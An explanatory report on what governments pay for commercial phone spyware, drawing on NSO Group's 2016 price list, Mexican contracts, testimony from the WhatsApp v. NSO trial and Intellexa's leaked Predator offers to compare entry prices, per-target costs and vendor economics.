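# What it costs a government to break into one particular person's phone

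## What a government buys when it buys phone spyware

Phone spyware is software that runs unseen on a person's phone and sends someone else copies of what it finds, usually messages, photographs, passwords and the phone's location. Many products can also switch on the microphone and camera. Some governments write their own spyware, while others buy it from vendors, companies that sell governments complete systems for taking over phones remotely. Google was tracking about 40 of these vendors when it published *Buying Spying* (2024). The best known is NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus. Intellexa, an alliance of firms first based in Cyprus and later in Greece, sells a system called Predator. Vendors say their customers use these products against crime and terrorism, but researchers keep finding them on the phones of journalists, opposition politicians and human rights workers.

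Spyware vendors are part of a supply chain. Independent researchers find flaws in phone software and write code to exploit them, brokers buy and resell that code, and vendors combine it with their own staff's work to build a product. Sometimes a reseller then sells the finished system to the government. In Ghana, Orient XXI reports, a firm named Infralocks Development Limited signed the contract with NSO for Pegasus in December 2015. Anyone in this chain can add a margin, so a price is hard to interpret without knowing who paid it and to whom.

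### The parts of the system

A modern phone runs each app in its own compartment, called a sandbox, so that a game cannot read the phone owner's messages. Spyware has to break out of the sandbox using exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to make a device do what its owner did not allow. One exploit is rarely enough, so attackers combine several into an exploit chain. In the usual sequence, as Google describes it, the first exploit runs the attacker's code inside an app such as the browser, the second escapes the sandbox, and the third takes full control of the operating system. Many of these exploits rely on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. Both such a flaw and an exploit that uses it are called a zero-day. A single chain often contains three or four zero-days.

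A successful chain installs the implant, the program that does the spying. The implant sends the data it collects through a series of relay servers, which hide the customer's identity, to a system where analysts can search it.

Much of what the customer pays for is equipment, installation, training and support rather than attack code. In *Predator Premium National System* (2021), an offer to an unnamed government agency, Intellexa offered to deliver all hardware and software within 90 days of the down payment and install everything at the customer's premises. The offer also included fourteen days of basic training, another fourteen on site, three-day refreshers every quarter, and round-the-clock technical support. In 2016, eight NSO employees travelled to Ghana to install the company's system and teach local staff to use it, according to Ghana Business News' *Revealed*. The customer also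 has costs of its own. Under Intellexa's offer, the agency had to provide the cloud services, internet domains and relay servers, and the quoted price did not include the operators' salaries.

A government also buys replacements for attacks that stop working. Phone makers repair flaws as they find them, and a chain of exploits fails if any one of the flaws it needs is repaired. On 14 April 2023 Google repaired two flaws in its Chrome browser that an Intellexa chain depended on. By Google's account, Intellexa's customers then had no working zero-day attack on Chrome for about 45 days. A new chain appeared in late May, but Google's researchers spotted it quickly, and a repair on 5 June disabled it after less than a week of use. A customer paying for a year of access would have lost about an eighth of it, at least against people it could reach only through Chrome.

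Rebuilding is slow because a zero-day exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time engineering, according to DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025). She also distinguishes buying exploits from what the trade calls "Access-as-a-Service", where the seller guarantees to maintain a finished product for a set period. A government that buys an exploit outright bears the risk that a repair will make it worthless next week. With a maintained system, the vendor takes on much of that risk, but not all of it. Intellexa's twelve-month warranty included updates and upgrades, but the company committed to supporting a particular phone or software version only once it had obtained the means to attack it. The customer also still needs the vendor after delivery. Internal NSO papers examined in Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) show the company and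 its customers working together closely and continually to keep Pegasus running.

### One click or none

The chain still has to reach the phone. In a one-click attack, the target must open a link, so the operator needs a message plausible enough to persuade them to tap it. A zero-click attack needs no action by the target. In 2021 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported an NSO chain that arrived through Apple's iMessage as a file, which the phone processed automatically without displaying a message to the owner.

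Customers will pay more for zero-click installation because a wary person may never open a link, even in a well-written message. Links also stay on the phone, where an investigator can later find them. According to Amnesty International's *Predator Files* (2023), zero-click has become the method of choice because it is more reliable and less likely to be discovered, but full zero-click chains are growing costlier to develop and more fragile to maintain. Both demand and difficulty therefore push the price up. Swift (2025) reported from the trial in *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* that NSO's executives acknowledged in court that Pegasus's financial value depended on zero-click installation.

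The rewards Apple pays researchers for reporting attacks give a rough idea of the price gap between zero-click and one-click chains, although they are not market prices. In October 2025 the company raised its top reward for a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million, and for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million. The top zero-click reward is now twice the one-click reward, down from four times.

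"Zero-click" on a price list can mean several things. Amnesty International treats it as a marketing term for any route that infects a phone without the user's help, and some of those routes require the attacker to be nearby or to have access to the target's network. A state with power over its own mobile operators can silently redirect a phone's web traffic so that an ordinary one-click chain works without a click, but this is of little use against someone living abroad. Online advertising is a newer route without that limit. Starks (2026), in *AdFection*, reports the Citizen Lab's finding that Discover-Tech, an Israeli advertising company, had delivered spyware that could infect a device as soon as an advert appeared on it. The researchers counted at least 45 targeted devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera and linked the attacks, with high confidence, to the Israeli vendor Candiru.

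### Slots, infections and extras

Vendors do not sell unlimited use. They ration it, and they do so in two units.

A concurrent slot lets a customer monitor one phone at a time and switch to another phone later. NSO priced its system by the slot in Europe, where customers paid a "standard price" for 15 devices at a time, according to testimony reported in The Times of Israel's *Israel's NSO ordered to pay Meta $168 million*. An infection allowance is the total number of successful infections a contract permits. Intellexa calls this a "magazine", as in a gun.

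Intellexa's 2021 offer combined 20 slots with an allowance of 400 infections. Over the 12-month warranty, 20 slots amount to 7,300 days of monitoring. A customer that used each infection on a different person could watch 400 people for about 18 days each. If it followed the same 20 people all year, it could infect each of them 20 times, or about once every 18 days.

The basic version of Predator does not survive a restart of the phone, and infecting the same phone again uses up another infection from the customer's allowance. Keeping it on a phone that is restarted every Sunday could use up 52 infections in a year. An allowance of 400 infections therefore covers at most 400 people, and possibly far fewer.

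Customers can buy persistence, the ability to survive a restart, as an extra. Google found that many decline it and plan to reinfect the phone instead, because an implant that stays in place is easier to detect. Cisco Talos observed that some vendors were so sure they could reinfect a phone that they did not bother with persistence.

Another common extra is the right to attack foreign numbers. Intellexa's basic offer covered only local SIM cards inside the customer's own country, and NSO also charged separately for phones abroad, according to testimony that The Jerusalem Post reported. On Intellexa's price list, foreign numbers would have added about a quarter to the basic price, so where a person lives can affect the cost of reaching them. Customers could also order further infections in packages of 100, or equipment for infecting phones over Wi-Fi from a backpack or a vehicle. Some vendors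 charge countries such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates more, according to TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* (2025).

### Four figures that press reports confuse

SecurityWeek's 2022 report on leaked Intellexa papers listed other known prices for comparison: a fee for installing NSO's software, a charge for hacking ten devices, the yearly cost of a Pegasus licence, and the most that brokers would pay for an exploit chain. The sums ranged from $500,000 to about $8 million. All of them may be correct, but they are prices for different things, and a reader who wants to know what it costs to hack a phone could pick any of them.

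The entry price is what a new customer pays before it can reach the first phone. With Intellexa this was the whole contract sum, because the software would become fully operational only after the customer had paid in full. The company asked for half as a down payment, 40% on delivery of the hardware and 10% after acceptance tests. Average cost per person is total spending divided by the number of people reached. Marginal cost is what one more infection costs a customer that already has the system. The price of an exploit covers only the attack code, without the implant, servers, training or support.

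In a hypothetical example, a state pays 10 million for a system with ten slots and an allowance of 200 infections. Each person needs only one infection, and the vendor sells another 100 infections for 1 million.

| People reached | Entry price | Average cost per person | Marginal cost of the next infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 million | close to zero |
| 10 | 10 million | 1 million | close to zero |
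| 200 | 10 million | 50,000 | 10,000, if the state uses the whole new package |

The marginal cost is close to zero for most of the contract, because one more infection takes only some staff time and one of the 200 the state has already paid for. But once ten people are under surveillance, every slot is full, and the state must drop someone or buy more slots to add an eleventh. After the 200th infection, it cannot buy one more for 10,000; it has to pay 1 million for the package, even if it wants to add only one person.

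Intellexa asked for 25% of the contract price for each further year of maintenance. At that rate, the invented state would pay another 2.5 million in the second year. If it added nobody to the original 200 people, the average cost per person would rise from 50,000 to 62,500.

Suppose the vendor paid 2 million for the exploit chain inside the system. That figure is not in the table, and you can't use it to work out any of the figures that are. The vendor can use the same chain for all its customers until a patch breaks it, so it recovers the 2 million from many contracts. One flaw in WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, brought NSO tens of millions of dollars in revenue, according to court documents described in CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack*.

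How well cost protects a person depends on whether a hostile state already owns a spyware system. If it does, it pays only the marginal cost of adding that person's phone, which is hardly an obstacle. If it doesn't, and it has no other targets, it must pay the full 10 million to break into one phone.

### Where the figures come from

Vendors rarely publish prices, so the public figures come from other evidence, including vendor offers, sworn testimony and signed contracts. Vendor offers are proposals to a possible customer, such as the Intellexa document of February 2021, which The New York Times published in December 2022. The sworn testimony comes mainly from the suit Meta filed against NSO in 2019, in which NSO executives gave evidence at a US trial in 2025. The same case made signed contracts public, including one between NSO and Ghana's telecom regulator, described in SecurityWeek's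 *Mysterious 'MMS Fingerprint' Hack Used by Spyware Firm NSO Group Revealed*.

The fourth kind is official counts of people targeted, which come from prosecutors, ministers or parliamentary inquiries. These counts contain no prices, but if the state's spending is also known, dividing it by the count gives an average cost per person. Counts from other sources do not always allow this. CTech reports that the court papers in Meta's case list 1,223 targets of the WhatsApp flaw in 51 countries, but that total combines the targets of many NSO customers, so it cannot be used to calculate an average for any one of them.

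## NSO Group's 2016 price list and its sales to Mexico

In September 2016, The New York Times reported Pegasus prices from NSO emails, contracts and commercial proposals provided by two people who had dealt with the company. NSO charged new customers a flat $500,000 for installation, plus a fee for their first targets that depended on the phone: $650,000 for ten iPhone or ten Android users, $500,000 for five BlackBerry users, and $300,000 for five users of Symbian, an operating system popular in the 2000s. Further targets cost $150,000 for ten, $250,000 for 20, $500,000 for 50 and $800,000 for 100. From the second year, NSO added an annual maintenance fee of 17% of the total price.

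### The price per person

A government that wanted to spy on a single iPhone user would have paid $1.15 million, because the smallest iPhone block in the article covered ten people. Spying on all ten would have cost an average of $115,000 each. Adding the block of 100 brought the total to $1.95 million, or about $17,700 for each of 110 people. The extra block cost $8,000 per person, but only a customer that had already spent $1.15 million could buy it.

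| People targeted | First-year price | Average cost per person | Average with a second year's maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,150,000 | $1,150,000 | $1,345,500 |
| 10 | $1,150,000 | $115,000 | $134,550 |
| 20 | $1,300,000 | $65,000 | $76,050 |
| 110 | $1,950,000 | about $17,700 | about $20,700 |

These sums assume that everyone on the customer's list carries an iPhone. A government can't choose its targets' phones, and if NSO sold the iPhone and Android blocks separately, covering both would have raised the entry price to $1.8 million. The article also doesn't make clear whether the starting prices and the extra blocks came from the same proposal, so adding them together is partly guesswork.

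The cost per person depends more on what counted as a target. The New York Times (2017) reported that NSO billed governments for the total number of surveillance targets, which suggests a fixed list of people. If the limit was instead ten people at a time, a customer that replaced all ten every month could have reached 120 people in a year, at less than $10,000 each. A target was probably a person rather than a phone, since NSO promised access to a target's "mobile devices", in the plural. In the later version of Pegasus that Amnesty International examined, operators could enter several phone numbers for one target.

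Other per-person figures are hard to reconcile with the list. *Gobierno Espía* (2017), a report by the Mexican digital rights group R3D, put the cost of a successful infection at around $77,000 and cited the 2016 article. That figure does not appear on the price list. The nearest match is the cost of 20 targets with a second year's maintenance, about $76,000 per target, but that may be a coincidence.

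### What a bigger order saved

Excluding the installation fee, the first ten iPhone users cost $65,000 each. For extra blocks of targets, the price per person fell from $15,000 to $12,500, then $10,000, then $8,000. Much of NSO's work, such as finding exploits and installing the servers, doesn't grow with each new target, so the company could afford to charge less for additional ones.

The discount for larger blocks was so steep that a customer could save money by buying more targets than it needed. A customer that needed 80 more could combine the blocks of 50, 20 and ten for $900,000, or buy 100 for $800,000 and have 20 to spare.

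Spare places are useful because spying on one person can mean attacking several. According to Amnesty International, NSO's training material suggested "close-circle infection", or attacking people around the target instead, when the target was too careful or had no smartphone. In Mexico, operators sent malicious links to the journalist Carmen Aristegui and then to her 16-year-old son, who was living in the United States. They also targeted the wife of Juan Pardinas, an anti-corruption campaigner who had ignored their messages. A customer that used three places to reach one person would pay $24,000 at the largest block's price, far less than the $65,000 for one of the first ten iPhone users.

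### The attorney general's 500 infections

Mexico was the first country to use Pegasus and has used it more than any other, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Times of Israel's *Mexico continues to target activists with Israeli-made Pegasus spyware*. R3D named three federal buyers: the defence ministry, the attorney general's office and CISEN, the civilian intelligence agency at the time. They bought through resellers. ARTICLE 19's *Ejército Espía* (2022) describes a network of companies, headed by KBH Track, that shared shareholders and legal representatives. One member, Proyectos y Diseños VME, received Pegasus-related payments from all three agencies. Another, Air Cap, took part in renewing the attorney general's licences in 2017.

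The best-documented purchase went through a different firm, Grupo Tech Bull. On 29 October 2014 Tomás Zerón, who ran the attorney general's criminal investigation agency, signed a $32 million contract with it for 500 Pegasus infections. According to El Quintana Roo, the anti-corruption group Mexicanos Contra la Corrupción y la Impunidad found that Tech Bull was a year old, had 50,000 pesos in capital and belonged to two men under 30 with no experience in national security. One of them said he knew nothing about the sale and had received no money from it.

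The contract cost $64,000 per infection. An administrative record of November 2015, which El Quintana Roo also reported, put the number of targets at 500. If each infection went to a different target, the average cost per person was also $64,000. On the 2016 list, the initial ten iPhone users and five blocks of 100 would have cost $5.15 million, or roughly $10,100 each for 510 people. The attorney general's office paid about six times as much. Even ten years of maintenance at 17% a year would have raised the list total only to about $13.9 million, so maintenance doesn't account for the difference.

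Part of the difference may be that the office bought features or support that the published proposals did not include. But there is also evidence of a large mark-up. Mexico's anti-money-laundering agency, the Unidad de Inteligencia Financiera, said in *En un Estado democrático no tiene cabida el espionaje político* (2021) that Tech Bull had the characteristics of a front company. A security firm called Balam had set it up, and Tech Bull received far more from the federal government than it passed on to its Israeli and Italian suppliers. The agency took this as a sign that Tech Bull had bought the technology to resell at inflated prices. NSO also seems to have wanted a larger share. El Quintana Roo reports that NSO had agreed a price with Balam for the 500 infections, then tried to raise it by 50% when it learned that the attorney general's office had already signed.

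Without the price that NSO and Balam first agreed, nobody can calculate how much of the $32 million was mark-up, so the contract is good evidence of what Mexico paid but not of what NSO charged.

### What the 61 million dollars covers

In July 2021, Mexico's security minister, Rosa Icela Rodríguez, said that two previous administrations had spent $61 million on Pegasus, which is the most quoted total for the country. Associated Press' *Mexico says officials spent $61 million on Pegasus spyware* (2021) attributed the sum to 31 contracts from the presidencies of Felipe Calderón and Enrique Peña Nieto, some of which may have been disguised as purchases of other equipment.

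The $61 million covers only the contracts found when Rodríguez's ministry searched its own archives and asked the bodies under it to do the same, according to Vocero (2021). Of the 31 contracts, the Federal Police had signed 16, the prison system seven, CISEN four, the Federal Protection Service two and the interior ministry two. The list doesn't include the attorney general's office or the defence ministry, two of the three buyers that R3D had named. The $61 million therefore leaves out the $32 million Tech Bull contract. Adding it brings the total to $93 million, not counting anything the army bought.

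Even the $61 million is uncertain. Rodríguez put the loss to the treasury at 1,970 million pesos, "more than 61 million dollars" in Vocero's account. At the average exchange rates of 2012 to 2018, that many pesos were worth between about $100 million and $155 million. Some contracts may have been in pesos and others in dollars, in which case the two sums should be added together. In Spanish, "more than 61 million" (*más de 61 millones*) differs from "plus 61 million" (*más 61 millones*) only by the word *de*. If she meant "plus", the 31 contracts cost between $160 million and $215 million. The published breakdown by agency doesn't settle the matter, because it lists the number of contracts but not their values.

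*Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* also mentions that Mexico paid $61 million over several years, which matches the minister's total. Calcalist's *Meta defeats NSO in spyware case, wins $168M over WhatsApp hack* reports that NSO earned $61.7 million from one WhatsApp flaw between mid-2018 and mid-2020, but that sum is unrelated and came from customers in many countries.

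Mexico's $61 million cannot be converted into an average cost per person, because neither Associated Press nor Vocero gave the number of targets that the 31 contracts covered. Pegasus customers targeted 423 people in the country through WhatsApp, but dividing by that number, which gives about $144,000 each, would combine spending on contracts from 2012 to 2018 with the targets of a single flaw that NSO was selling from mid-2018. Associated Press also mentioned a list of about 700 phone numbers for Mexico that NSO's clients had reportedly selected for possible surveillance, but did not link it to the contracts.

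The minister's total is one of several in circulation, which cover different buyers and periods:

| Sum | Buyer | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $15 million | Mexico, for three projects | Three years, in emails dated 2013 | Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| $32 million | Attorney general's office | Contract of October 2014 | Unidad de Inteligencia Financiera |
| About $80 million | At least three federal agencies | 2011 to 2017 | The New York Times |
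| $61 million, or 1,970 million pesos | Security ministry's agencies, CISEN and the interior ministry | 2012 to 2018 | Vocero |

The $80 million and the $61 million can't be added together, because both may include CISEN's purchases. Global Voices' *Mexico's Attorney General Secretly Purchased Costly Spyware (Again)* (2016) gave a smaller figure for the attorney general's office, $15 million for 2014 and 2015, which it took from the newspaper Reforma. The Tech Bull contract, which was for more than twice that amount, is better evidence.

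A week before Rodríguez spoke, Santiago Nieto, the head of the anti-money-laundering agency, had put total spending at about $300 million for 2012 to 2018. Mexico News Daily's *Government spent US $300 million on spyware, including kickbacks* described all of it as spending on NSO's products, but the Associated Press said the total might cover all surveillance purchases, or contracts that officials had not yet identified. Nieto suspected that some of the money had gone to officials as kickbacks. For these reasons, dividing the total by a number of phones would reveal little about the price of spyware.

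All these totals end before the presidency of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who took office in December 2018 and promised never to use spyware. But in an interview reproduced by the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house of Mexico's Congress, R3D's director Luis Fernando García said official documents showed that the defence ministry spent almost 140 million pesos in 2019, about $7 million at that year's rate, on a "remote information monitoring system". The seller was NSO's exclusive distributor in Mexico, which ARTICLE 19 identifies as Comercializadora Antsua. NSO's director had granted Antsua the right to represent the company there from March 2018.

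### Why the 2016 prices no longer apply

The prices may already have been old when they were published. The article gives no date for the proposals, some of the accompanying emails were from 2013, and NSO was still quoting prices for Symbian phones, which were no longer popular.

The product has also changed. NSO's proposals already advertised "over-the-air stealth installation", but the attacks that R3D documented in Mexico between January 2015 and July 2016 were text messages with a link. Pardinas received several, including a false death notice and a warning about armed men outside his house, and opened none of them. ARTICLE 19 notes that by 2019 Pegasus could enter a phone through a missed WhatsApp video call, so each place on a customer's target list became more valuable.

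Zero-click access also allowed shorter infections, because an operator who can get in at almost any time can copy months of old messages in one visit and leave. The Citizen Lab found that the devices of Raymundo Ramos, a Mexican human rights defender, were compromised on about 28 August, 2 September and 3 September 2020. Ramos would count once under a licence based on the number of people targeted, but could count three times under one based on the number of infections. A customer paying for concurrent slots could use his slot for someone else between attacks.

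According to Amnesty International, later Pegasus licences limited the number of unique targets, the number of simultaneous infections and the countries a customer could reach. The 2016 article mentions only a limit on targets, so its prices can't be applied to these licences, even after adjusting for inflation. By 2019 a European customer would pay $7 million, about six times the entry price in the 2016 article.

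## NSO Group's prices as told in court

Newer Pegasus prices became public through a lawsuit. In October 2019 WhatsApp and its owner, Meta, sued NSO in a federal court in California, accusing it of using a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to attack more than 1,400 users. On 20 December 2024 the court ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case*, by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk. That left the jury to decide only how much NSO should pay, so NSO's income and costs became central to the trial. In May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, which the judge later cut to about $4.4 million.

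### The standard price in Europe

The best evidence on price comes from Sarit Bizinsky Gil, NSO's vice president of global business operations, who testified under oath in September 2024 as the company's chosen representative on the financial terms of its contracts. Meta's *Designation List Report* (2025) transcribes the extracts that the jury saw. A WhatsApp lawyer asked Gil for the list price, from 2018 to 2020, of "15 concurrent targets, triggered only". She replied that, as far as she remembered, the standard price for Europe was around $7 million.

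The words "triggered only", which Raphael Satter left out when he reported the figure for Reuters, change what the $7 million bought. NSO called its methods of getting the implant onto a phone "vectors" and sold two kinds, triggered and covert. Gil did not define either kind in the published extracts. TechCrunch took "covert" to mean stealthy methods such as zero-click attacks. If that is right, a triggered vector is probably a one-click attack, and the standard price would have covered only people who could be tricked into opening a link.

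Gil said covert vectors cost another $1 million or $1.5 million, though she did not remember exactly. The right to use Pegasus outside the customer's country could add "1 million to 2 million, maybe". At least one customer had bought that right, and she did not recall it ever doubling the price.

| What a European customer bought | Entry price | Price per concurrent slot |
|---|---|---|
| 15 slots, triggered vectors, home country only | $7 million | about $467,000 |
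| The same, with covert vectors | $8 million to $8.5 million | $533,000 to $567,000 |
| The same, with covert vectors and use abroad | $9 million to $10.5 million | $600,000 to $700,000 |

A European government that wanted covert access to one person abroad would therefore have paid $9 million to $10 million, or $10.5 million if both extras cost the highest amounts Gil mentioned. It would have had 14 unused slots. These are recollections of prices four to six years old, so the sums for the extras are less certain than the $7 million.

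Moving the slots between phones would bring the average cost per person well below the price per slot. If the contract lasted a year and the customer changed all 15 targets every month, the customer could target 180 people, at about $39,000 each at the standard price or $50,000 to $58,000 with both extras. But Gil's published testimony doesn't mention the length of the contract or any limit on the total number of people. Later Pegasus licences did limit the total, and a low limit would rule out this much rotation.

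WhatsApp's court filings give another price. NSO charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence that included its WhatsApp vectors, according to a damages expert quoted in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*. This is hard to reconcile with Gil's account, because the WhatsApp vectors were zero-click and a European customer that bought them as an extra should have paid at least $8 million. The expert may have left out equipment, or the $7 million may have covered more than a year. Either way, the $6.8 million and $7 million figures are probably not estimates of the same thing, despite being so close.

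### Why customers paid such different sums

NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, told the court that customers paid "somewhere in the range" between $3 million and "ten times that", according to TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*. The standard European price is near the bottom of that range, and even with both extras it is only about a third of the maximum.

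A customer that paid $30 million must therefore have bought something more, or paid a higher rate. Extra slots are the obvious possibility. At $467,000 each, $30 million would buy 64 slots, and probably more if NSO still gave volume discounts like those it offered in 2016. The price may also have depended on the customer's country. Saudi Arabia reportedly paid $55 million, well above Shohat's range, but that sum may cover several years or several purchases, as Mexico's $61 million did.

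The date of a customer's first purchase also affected what it paid later. Gil testified that NSO had no covert vectors in 2013, so its early customers had bought systems without them. Once NSO had developed some, it offered them to those customers as an "upsell", while newer customers could get them in their original deal. One government might therefore have paid for its system in a single contract, and another for an identical system in instalments over several years.

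Competition affected prices too. In January 2018 NSO released a version of Pegasus with its first zero-click vector for a broad range of Android phones. In sworn testimony that Meta also published, Shohat said that the value of such a capability depended on whether competitors had it. He knew of no competitor that had it in 2018 and 2019, but believed some did by August 2024. Gil's prices therefore come from a period when NSO had an advantage it later lost. Losing that advantage should have made it harder to charge extra for zero-click access to Android phones, although the cost of finding new exploits may have pushed prices up.

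### Paying for access, whatever the method

Pegasus did not let customers choose which zero-click vector to use. Shohat said customers did not care which one they used "as long as they get the intelligence they need". A former employee of NSO's American affiliate said the customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system did the rest. Customers therefore paid for access by whatever method NSO had working at the time.

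Keeping a method working was difficult. NSO called its WhatsApp methods Hummingbird. In December 2018, an employee warned colleagues that a change to WhatsApp's servers had made every installation fail. Ramon Eshkar, an NSO executive whose testimony Meta published, confirmed that the company's researchers got Hummingbird working again in at least one such case.

The vector failed again in May 2019. Eshkar wrote to colleagues that NSO was removing it from customers' systems because any further attempt would fail and leave a trace. He also told them to work out the effect on "expected deals", so the failure threatened future sales as well as existing customers' access. NSO then used another WhatsApp vector, Erised, from late 2019 until May 2020, even after WhatsApp sued.

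The testimony on price doesn't mention refunds for customers that had paid $1 million or more for covert vectors and then lost one.

### What Pegasus costs NSO

NSO's research and development unit, which finds flaws in software and ways to exploit them, spent about $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. At the standard European price of 2018 to 2020, NSO would have needed more than eight new contracts to cover the unit's 2024 spending. By the time of the trial, the whole company was spending around $10 million a month, mostly on salaries. NSO and its parent company, Q Cyber, had between 350 and 380 employees.

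Little of this spending depends on the number of targets, and each installation has fixed costs. Eshkar testified that NSO staff first told the customer what cooling, electricity and floor space the servers needed, then inspected the site, mounted the machines in racks, installed the software and tested it. Installation also included connecting the system to NSO's operations centre. A government with one target would need much of the same equipment and work as one with many, which helps explain the high entry price.

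The cost of research also helps to explain why NSO can't simply sell single infections at a low price. At $50,000 each, NSO would have to sell almost 1,200 a year just to cover research spending at its 2024 level. Contracts worth several million dollars bring in the money sooner and from fewer customers, and NSO has to vet each customer, install the system for them and support them.

NSO was losing money even at these prices. It reported losses of $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, when it had $5.1 million in the bank, or about two weeks' spending at the 2025 rate. Shohat told the court, "To be honest, I don't think we're able to pay anything," but he had a reason to stress the company's difficulties because the jury was deciding how much it should pay. The research figures are less suspect than his remarks about the future because NSO supplied financial documents, but both came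 from the defendant.

NSO seems to have made a profit of between $21.31 million and $40.24 million from its WhatsApp vectors over about two years, according to a Meta document described by CTech and based partly on NSO's data. The range is wide because the profit depends on how much of NSO's research spending an accountant assigns to WhatsApp. Any estimate of what one infection costs the vendor has the same problem.

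### Why revenue divided by targets misleads

Dividing the $61.71 million that NSO earned from the WhatsApp vectors by the 1,223 identified targets gives about $50,500 per person, but this isn't the price of hacking a phone, mainly because the two numbers cover different periods.

WhatsApp's complaint concerned attacks in April and May 2019, and the 1,223 people appear to be most of the roughly 1,400 targets it identified. The revenue covers nine quarters, starting in April 2018. NSO earned $31.06 million of it in 2019, or about $5.2 million in an average two months. That is only about $4,200 for each of the 1,223 people. This isn't a real price either, because customers paid for access over a longer period, but it shows how much the answer depends on the dates used.

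The full number of targets is unknown. NSO's head of research, Tamir Gazneli, put the number of devices at "between hundreds and tens of thousands", according to Slashdot's *Court Documents*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. The average would be about $123,000 per device for 500 devices and about $3,100 for 20,000. Gazneli also said at the trial that NSO had broken into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, which makes the lowest estimates unlikely but still leaves a wide range.

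The revenue figure is also uncertain because customers bought a system with several ways into a phone, and someone had to decide how much of each payment to attribute to WhatsApp. NSO disputed the material CTech described, calling it an interpretation of information taken out of context. The list of 1,223 includes people who were targeted even if the attack on their phone failed.

Even a correct average would hide large differences between customers. If one government paid $8 million and used Pegasus against four people, each person targeted cost it $2 million. If another paid the same and targeted 400, each cost $20,000. The average across both governments would be just under $40,000 per person.

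The list by country doesn't distinguish between these customers, because it records where each target was rather than which government attacked them. For example, it includes 11 people in Syria, where NSO could not sell Pegasus.

### American numbers and American customers

For years NSO has said that Pegasus cannot attack phone numbers with the American country code, +1. Its lawyer told the court of a "single exception", a version specially configured for demonstrations to potential US government customers. The New York Times had reported in 2022 that NSO attacked an American number in a test for the FBI. After the test, the FBI reportedly decided not to use Pegasus.

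NSO could make a version of Pegasus that attacked American numbers, but chose not to offer it to its foreign customers. Paying the extra $1 million to $2 million for use abroad therefore would not have let those customers break into the phone of an engineer with a +1 number.

The bar covers US phone numbers, so a person in the United States with a foreign SIM card could still be at risk. One of the 1,223 targets was in the United States. CTech suggested that a foreign agency might have used Pegasus there, but the available evidence does not identify the customer or the number. The targeting may also have been a demonstration.

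The CIA and the FBI together paid NSO $7.6 million, according to court records that Satter cited. The New York Times had earlier reported that the CIA paid for Djibouti's purchase of NSO spyware and that the FBI bought the product for testing. The total is close to the standard European price, but it covers at least two purchases, and there is no breakdown showing what Djibouti's system or the FBI's test cost.

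NSO had less success with other American agencies. A former employee who marketed Pegasus in the United States and Canada from 2016 to 2018 testified that he had approached police departments in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, among others, but had closed no deals.

### The injunction and NSO's position since

On 17 October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted WhatsApp a permanent injunction against NSO. The terms she approved in *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) barred NSO from reverse-engineering WhatsApp's code or creating new WhatsApp accounts, and required it to delete the code it had related to the app. She did not extend the injunction to Meta's other services or to NSO's government customers.

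Hamilton also cut the punitive damages from $167,254,000 to $4,002,471, nine times the $444,719 the jury had awarded as compensation. She considered nine to one the highest ratio the law allowed in this case. NSO's total bill fell to about $4.4 million, less than two-thirds of the standard price of one European contract. The original award equalled about 24 such contracts.

The injunction looked like the greater threat. NSO had argued that the terms WhatsApp wanted would "force NSO out of business", because Pegasus was its main product. NSO had also been on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, since November 2021.

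In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that it had broken the injunction by targeting WhatsApp users again. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 new accounts with technical features that the company associated with NSO's testing. Hamilton refused on 16 October (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts, fearing that spyware companies would learn to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled that the remaining evidence was not "clear and convincing", which left open whether NSO was behind the accounts.

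Pegasus is still in use. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (October 2026) reported with high confidence that someone had used it in 2026 to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement.

In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to data collected with Pegasus (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). Prosecutors had charged nine people in Poland's investigation of the surveillance. NSO has long denied having this access and says only its customers operate the system. WhatsApp's lawyers had already challenged part of that account, citing Eshkar's testimony to argue that NSO set up and controlled the servers that installed Pegasus and delivered the stolen data to the customer. But Eshkar also testified that, as far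 as he knew, the collected information was stored on the customer's premises.

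## Intellexa's leaked offers for Predator

Most of what outsiders know about NSO's later prices comes from what its executives remembered in court. For Predator, two of Intellexa's written offers have leaked, one from February 2021 and one from 2022. Both give an asking price and list what the customer would get for it. A Ukrainian intelligence agency turned down the 2021 offer, according to Mazzetti, Bergman and Stevis-Gridneff in *How the Global Spyware Industry Spiraled Out of Control*.

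Ukraine's reasons are unclear. It had earlier tried to buy Pegasus, but Israel stopped NSO from selling it there for fear of harming relations with Russia. Intellexa may have thought it could charge Ukraine more than it could charge a customer who could buy either product. Intellexa gave the agency about six weeks, until 31 March 2021, to accept.

### The 2021 price list

The basic system cost €13.6 million. The New York Times converted this to $14.3 million at the exchange rate of December 2022, but at the average rate for 2021 it was about $16.1 million. Intellexa listed the attack software, hardware, project management, training and first year of support as "included" without pricing them separately, so the offer doesn't show how much of the money was for the attack itself.

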